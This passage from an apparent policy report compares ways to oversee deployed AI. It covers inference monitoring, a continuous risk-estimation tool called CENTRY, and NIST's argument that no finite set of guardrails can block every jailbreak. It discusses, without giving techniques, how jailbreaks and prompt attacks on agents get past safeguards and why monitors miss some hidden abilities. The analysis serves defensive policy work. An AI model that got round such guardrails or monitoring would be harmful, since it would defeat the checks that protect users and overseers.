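| Monitoring | 4 of 6, including counts of reasoning tokens and records of which customer made a request | Classifying tasks from activity inside the model (near-term); measuring energy per request (speculative) |
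| Verification | 4 of 7, including signed records of an agent's actions and reports of capability tests | Proof from secure hardware that a certain model ran (near-term); cryptographic proofs and hardware certificates for each answer (need research) |
| Enforcement | 7 of 7, including rate limits, output filters and ways to shut off access | None |

"Currently deployable" means that a major provider already uses the underlying technology, not that a regulator could rely on it. For example, providers already report the results of capability tests, but nobody can yet prove cryptographically that a reported result is genuine.

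Ansari based the ratings on product documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with a lighter review of Amazon's. A second person rated seven of the twenty mechanisms and agreed on five. The second rater was one step more cautious on the other two, which Ansari counts as deployable. Using the second rater's ratings, thirteen mechanisms would count as deployable, so the broad conclusion doesn't depend on the disagreement, though seven mechanisms are a small sample.

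The simplest duty would be for providers to keep records and review heavy use more closely. Suppose a provider had to review any task that used more than 10^20 FLOP of inference. For a model with 200 billion parameters, that is 250 million tokens, or about $140 of chip time under the assumptions used earlier. Many ordinary programmers and scientists would exceed that threshold. As models became more efficient, a dangerous task could also fall below it, so an inference threshold would go out of date just as a training threshold does. Records of what an agent did would stay useful for longer than a limit on its compute.

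Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on the public's privacy more than monitoring a training run does, because requests can reveal someone's illness or legal trouble. And the provider has no records of use when a person runs a downloaded model on their own computer.

Duties on the use of AI can also be too broad. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affects decisions about jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a small business might have needed both just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A narrower definition could avoid that result, but it wouldn't give a small business the expertise to find a dangerous tendency that the developer missed in training.

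### Estimating risk continuously

Banerjee and Raju's *CENTRY* (2026) proposes software that would keep estimating an AI system's risk while the system runs. The software's main input is the AI system's interactions with its surroundings. It also uses prior estimates of how risky the data, hardware and model are, and it can learn from records that link past failures to their causes.

The software predicts what the system will do next and compares the prediction with what happens. A large difference counts as a surprise. It then estimates which of the three components best explains the surprise, updates its beliefs and makes the next prediction. The output is a risk rating for each component, which it compares with a risk budget:

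data risk + hardware risk + model risk ≤ total risk budget

For example, the bank might set a budget of $600 of expected harm a day for its chatbot, with current ratings of $150 for data, $50 for hardware and $250 for the model, or $450 in total. Suppose the vendor then installs a new model without telling anyone. The chatbot starts giving unexpected answers about joint accounts, and the model's rating rises to $480. The total is now $680, which is over budget, so the software could switch back to the old model or send customers asking about joint accounts to staff, without waiting for the next review.

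An increase in inference compute could show up in the same way if it changed the chatbot's behaviour. But if the new model could write malware and no customer asked it to, the interactions might look normal. Continuous estimation therefore can't replace tests designed to find dangerous abilities.

So far, the support for CENTRY consists of mathematical guarantees and one illustrative example. The guarantees, on matters such as budget limits and detection time, all depend on stated assumptions. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that behaviour alone may not reveal which component caused a problem. Their three components also leave out human oversight, outside tools and the setting in which people use the system. A bank would still have to decide what counts as harm and how much to accept, as it does under NIST's framework. It would also have to store and analyse customers' conversations.

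### NIST's case for constant updating

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical result by Apostol Vassilev, one of its senior scientists. According to NIST, the result proves that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible adversarial prompt, so developers should stop treating security as a job they finish once.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true statement. The argument has four steps:

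1. A policy has infinitely many prompts to block, because an attacker can always make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text, such as a question about the weather.
2. Only finitely many computer programs are shorter than a given length, so infinitely many forbidden prompts have no program that short to generate them.
3. Suppose the guardrails could prove this about a particular prompt. A short program could then search through all possible proofs, find that one and print the prompt.
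4. The prompt would then have a short program after all, which is a contradiction. Some true statements about forbidden prompts are therefore beyond what the guardrails can prove.

This version assumes unlimited prompt length and computing power. Vassilev gives a second version for real systems, which limit prompt length. Both versions assume that the guardrails are finite and that attackers use text prompts.

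The link between this theorem and jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) is weaker than NIST's announcement suggests. The unprovable statement is about how short a program could generate a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without proving that statement. For example, a chatbot that refused every request would be useless, but nobody could jailbreak it.

Vassilev's other evidence is more persuasive. A request to explain how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief, and no list of rules can reliably distinguish them. Vassilev also cites experiments in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. This evidence is a good reason to expect new jailbreaks even without the theorem.

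Vassilev recommends that testers constantly search for new attacks, that developers update the guardrails against them, and that organisations limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make attacks unprofitable. If a thief spends $5,000 to find a jailbreak that lets them steal $300 a day from a bank's customers, they make $4,000 if the bank takes 30 days to fix it, but lose $2,000 if it takes ten. A lower limit on transfers would have a similar effect.

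Constant testing is expensive, as NIST acknowledges, and the theorem doesn't show how much testing is enough. The approach also deals with attacks on guardrails. It would help a bank whose chatbot had gained the ability to move money, but a developer couldn't use it to determine when a more capable model needed stronger protection.

### How the proposals answer the criticism

| Proposal | Fixed compute thresholds | Systems that change between reviews | Unusual hardware |
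|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled revision | Helps if revisions keep up with efficiency | Little help | Little help, because someone still has to count operations |
| Relative threshold | Follows the growth of training runs, but not efficiency | Little help | Little help, for the same reason |
| Several criteria | Helps catch efficient and widely used models | Helps if developers repeat the tests after changes | Helps, because test scores and user numbers don't depend on the chip |
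| Rules for companies | Avoids the problem for large developers only | Helps through regular reports | Helps, because spending is measurable on any hardware |
| Duties on use | Covers inference, which training thresholds leave out | Helps where a provider keeps records | Mixed, because some verification needs particular chips |
| CENTRY | Doesn't need a compute threshold | Made for this, but without a field trial | Could help in principle, since it rates hardware separately |
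| NIST's constant updating | Doesn't need a compute threshold | Helps keep guardrails current, but doesn't measure new abilities | Mostly unaffected |
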